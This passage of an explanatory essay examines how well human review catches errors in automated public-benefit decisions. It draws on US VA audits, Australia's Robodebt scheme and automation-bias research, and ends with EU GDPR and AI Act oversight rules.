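| Every refusal | 100,000 | 5,000 | All 15,000 errors in grants |
| Appeals | 5,250 | 500 | Errors that nobody notices or contests |

Targeted checks find more errors per file than random checks if warning signs, such as contradictory records, predict errors well. They miss a file that contains a stranger's wages but is otherwise consistent. The agency also cannot use them to estimate its overall error rate, because the files they select are not typical.

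Reviewing every refusal protects people who would otherwise get nothing, but at 20 minutes a file it takes about 20 full-time employees, compared with two for the random sample. If an agency assigns only two people, they have two minutes for each refusal.

Appeals bring in information that no reviewer has, because claimants know whether they ever worked for the employer in their file. The table assumes that 10% of wrongly refused people and 5% of correctly refused people appeal. The other 4,500 wrongly refused people may not understand the refusal letter, may not know they can appeal, or may be too ill to do so. Overpaid people rarely appeal, although they may later have to repay the excess.

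### Automated death benefits for veterans' families

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died because of their military service. Software now decides many of these claims. It scans documents such as the death certificate, extracts data and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets all the rules, the software can grant it, authorise the payment and produce the letter without human involvement. Claims that it cannot grant go to staff, so a person handles every potential refusal of this benefit.

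VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits the department independently. Its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 of the grants, from September 2023 to August 2024. The auditors checked a random sample of 160. They drew half of it from cases involving high blood pressure as a cause of death, because early tests had suggested a higher risk of mistakes in such cases.

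| Problem | Cases in the sample | Estimate for all 8,100 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | At least 190 (2%) |

Nearly every decision or letter had a legal or procedural deficiency, but the evidence supported most of the grants. The headline of Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) is therefore exaggerated. Some of the deficiencies still matter to survivors. A finding in their favour, for example that military service caused the death, binds later officials unless it was clearly wrong. A widow whose letter leaves out such a finding may not know she can rely on it if VA reopens her case.

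The wrong payments came to at least $2.7 million and included both overpayments and underpayments. The software's errors included granting benefits for a death unrelated to military service, not verifying that the claimant was eligible, setting the wrong starting date, and leaving out an allowance for a caregiver. The 2% is deliberately cautious. The auditors' central estimate was 418 decisions, or about 5%, but it rests on only nine cases and has a range of 124 to 713.

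VA's own quality checks missed most of the deficiencies because reviewers used a shorter checklist for automated claims than for manual ones. It covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit, but not everything the law requires in a letter. An analyst had reported in April 2020 that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, but VA closed the report that month without acting on it. When the auditors looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

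VA only partly accepted the auditors' recommendations. It insisted that the decisions "comply with all legal requirements", and argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not specify which document must contain them. It also questioned how the auditors had concluded that high blood pressure claims were more prone to error. The auditors replied that they had not concluded this and had only sampled more of these claims. VA's legal objection is hard to reconcile with its own pension staff's agreement in 2025 with the findings about evidence and letters.

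VA's third objection was that automated claims do not need the same checklist as manual ones, because the manual checklist is designed to detect differences between employees. This is partly right. Software with fixed rules treats identical claims identically, so a careful check of a few letters can reveal a defect in thousands. But someone has to compare those letters with the law, which the shorter checklist did not require.

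The auditors also criticised the plan VA gave Congress, which did not disclose that software granted some death benefits without human involvement. The PACT Act, a 2022 law on veterans' benefits, required VA to explain how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA's lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirations, since the law says "should". VA OIG closed its recommendations on the checklist and the plan in July 2026, but its main recommendation, on correcting the automation, was still open in August.

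### Refusals without review, and review without reading

Human review of refusals works only if the software correctly identifies the claims that need it. In January 2023, a new law entitled more families to the cost of transporting a veteran's body, but the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did not update its burial-claims software until August. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) estimates that the software wrongly refused transport costs in 4,000 of 12,500 claims instead of passing them to staff. VA corrected these refusals before the auditors reviewed them. In another 4,700 claims, the letter contained no decision on transport costs, so the family might not have known there was anything to contest.

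Overall, 83% of the burial claims contained an error and 16% were underpaid, by about $950 on average. The software handled the simpler parts well, getting 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances right. VA reports that the average processing time also fell, from 75 days in 2019 to 38 days in June 2023.

A human reviewer can be just as unreliable. In Philadelphia, one senior employee gave final approval to about 85,300 disability decisions in three years, 19 times the national average for the job. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) reports that the employee averaged 4.7 minutes per claim, compared with about 21 minutes for others in the same role. The auditors checked 32 approvals from the first half of 2024 and found errors in 27. A regional director had warned the office in October 2023 that nobody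 could physically do the job properly at that speed. But the employee contributed more than a third of the office's target for completed claims, and local managers defended the arrangement.

VA normally checked three random cases a month for each such employee. This was less than 1% of the Philadelphia employee's work, and the employee met the quality standard in all three years. The small sample cannot fully explain that result. If 84% of the approvals contained an error, as the auditors estimated, the chance that three random ones were all correct was 0.16³, or about 0.4%. Either the quality reviewers overlooked errors or they did not count many of the problems that the auditors counted, so checking more cases in the same way would not have solved the problem.

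### Faster decisions and disputed accuracy

For most disability claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), software collects evidence and an employee makes the decision. A tool called Automated Decision Support summarises a veteran's records, which can run to thousands of pages. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a report by VA's inspector general, found that early summaries of blood pressure records left out readings and medicines. An internal review had rated the same summaries 100% accurate, but a contractor later found deficiencies in every summary it examined. The auditors checked 60 decisions and found that 16 were wrong, mainly because staff had received guidance that differed from VA's manual. VA had checked the quality of only three of the project's 183 decisions and found no errors. It has since improved the tool, and the inspector general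 accepted its progress in December 2025, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military.

Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that a senior official told Congress in April 2026 that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days to 81 since January 2025. The official also said that accuracy was above 94%, the highest in two years. That figure counts each medical issue separately. By VA's own count, only 83.31% of whole claims were correct. The two figures are compatible, because if each issue independently has a 94% chance of being right, a claim with three issues has an 83% chance (0.94³) of being entirely right.

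Other evidence suggests that errors remain common. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (2026) reports that pending requests for a second review have doubled since January 2025. VA denied 35% of claims in the 2024 fiscal year and 39% in the last three months of 2025. About 9,600 of the more than 10,000 cases that reached the federal court for veterans' appeals in the 2025 fiscal year contained errors. None of these figures measures accuracy across all claims. Faster processing produces more decisions to appeal, and VA says that the share appealed has stayed at about 11%. The few cases that reach the court are far from typical. An audit director in the inspector general's office gave stronger evidence, telling NOTUS that the office's auditors find a higher error rate than VA does because VA uses a limited checklist.

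*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, November 2026) reports complaints from VA employees that an automated tool for speeding up reviews makes mistakes that can lead to delayed or denied benefits. Their experience is good evidence that the tool makes mistakes, but it can't establish how often. VA's benefits arm also lost 2,400 claims processors, imposed mandatory overtime and made productivity targets harder to meet, so any change in accuracy could come from the software, the pressure on staff or both.

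### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme that became known as Robodebt left much of the work of correcting its software to the people it accused of being overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme looked for overpayments going back to 2010. Its software, which did not rely on machine learning, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person provided no other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the period.

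Suppose a woman has no income in the first half of the year and correctly receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her tax record shows $26,000, so the software gives her an average income of $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, the calculation is

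entitlement = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 a fortnight

alleged debt = 13 × (500 − 50) = $5,850

In fact she owes nothing. Many people who claim benefits have incomes that vary as hers did.

Staff could previously ask an employer for details when records did not match. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. A person who had lost them, or whose letter went to an old address, could end up with a debt. This reversed the burden of proof, because the law required the government to prove that somebody owed money.

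The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The government wrongfully recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people, about $2,000 each (The New Daily, 2023). Debt collectors contacted some of them. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). Its report concluded that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

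Years before the Robodebt scheme ended, tribunals were repeatedly rejecting debts that relied on averaging. Each decision applied only to the person who had appealed, so the department could accept the loss and keep using the rule on everyone else. It stopped raising debts solely on the basis of averaging in November 2019, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, and the Federal Court ruled against the scheme that year. The government settled with victims in 2020 and in 2025 agreed to pay a further $475 million.

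Robodebt's software carried out the calculation that officials had chosen, and did not learn from data, explore or drift. A test of whether it divided annual incomes correctly would have found no fault. Comparing a few hundred averaged incomes with real payslips would have revealed the problem before anyone received a letter. A legal check would have too, but in the preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner remarks on "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality".

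### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lists among its AI projects a program that would propose a disability rating for an employee to approve. VA told The War Horse that it has paused this project indefinitely. The accuracy of the ratings would depend on whether employees noticed bad proposals. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, suggest that employees would often miss them. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026) warned Congress that errors by generative AI may be hard to detect because even its designers may not fully understand how it produces an answer.

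In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all could see instruments that were always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two thirds of the time.

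Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, at 82% and 46%, but still misclassified most scans when the suggestion was wrong.

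Some experiments have found no special deference to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch studies, the last with 1,345 civil servants, in which participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than identical advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more cautious. The result also doesn't show that people detect bad advice.

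The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the county's risk tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. Staff could form their own view because they also had information from the caller and the family's records. An employee who sees only a summary prepared by the software has much less to check it against.

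A reviewer must also avoid overturning correct decisions, which are far more common than wrong ones. Suppose someone reviews 10,000 of the decisions in the first example, corrects 80% of the 200 errors and wrongly changes 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 160 errors and creates 490, so the total rises from 200 to 530. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so frequent agreement with the software is no evidence that a reviewer is paying attention.

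Explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. However, participants liked the most effective designs least. These designs also take time, which an agency that measures staff by completed claims may not allow.

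*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of these experiments measured average performance, so they provide weaker evidence about the rare, serious errors that reviewers are often there to catch.

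### Can a human reviewer make a bad tool look safe?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. As a result, it argues, the policies give a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed tools and makes it easier to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

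When members of Congress asked whether an automated system could deny claims, a VA official replied that the automation "will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. This may be true of the tool, Automated Decision Support, but it can still cause a wrongful denial. If its summary leaves out a crucial medical record and a hurried employee relies on that summary, the veteran loses the benefit even though the employee made the decision.

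Green would require an agency to justify, before using an algorithm, why it is suitable for the decision and to present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. The Philadelphia office would have had to test whether someone could find errors in 4.7 minutes, perhaps by including files with known mistakes.

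The Allegheny staff did correct a faulty tool, so oversight can work. Green's proposal allows for this, because a county with such evidence could present it. A harder objection is that an agency unable to prove its oversight works would go back to unaided staff, who may make as many errors and be just as biased, as Amsterdam found with its caseworkers. A fair rule would require the same evidence about the existing process.

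Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) add in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be involved to treat people with dignity or to make somebody accountable, as well as to correct errors. A claimant may want to explain their circumstances to a person even if this rarely changes the result. That is a good reason to offer a conversation, but not for telling the public that the conversation makes the decisions accurate. Green's argument is most convincing about reviewers who have little time and see the same data as the software. It is less convincing about appeals to someone who can hear new evidence and has the authority to change the decision.

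### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, present their view and contest the decision.

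Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have said that an organisation cannot avoid it just by having an employee click a button, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company might have been responsible for explaining the result to her. The court did not define how much influence counts as strong, so a lender that weighs a score against other evidence may still fall outside Article 22.

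The court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because her credit was too poor according to an automated assessment. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data had been used in the assessment and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but a description of how different data would have changed the result might satisfy the law. If the credit company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two interests. In the Robodebt example, the woman would have learned from such an explanation that her debt was based on an assumed income of $1,000 a fortnight when she had none, and she needed that information to contest it.

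The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including most credit scoring and many decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. It also mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could formally comply without knowing whether its oversight works.

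These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even once they apply, they would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to fixed formulas as well as to models that learn.
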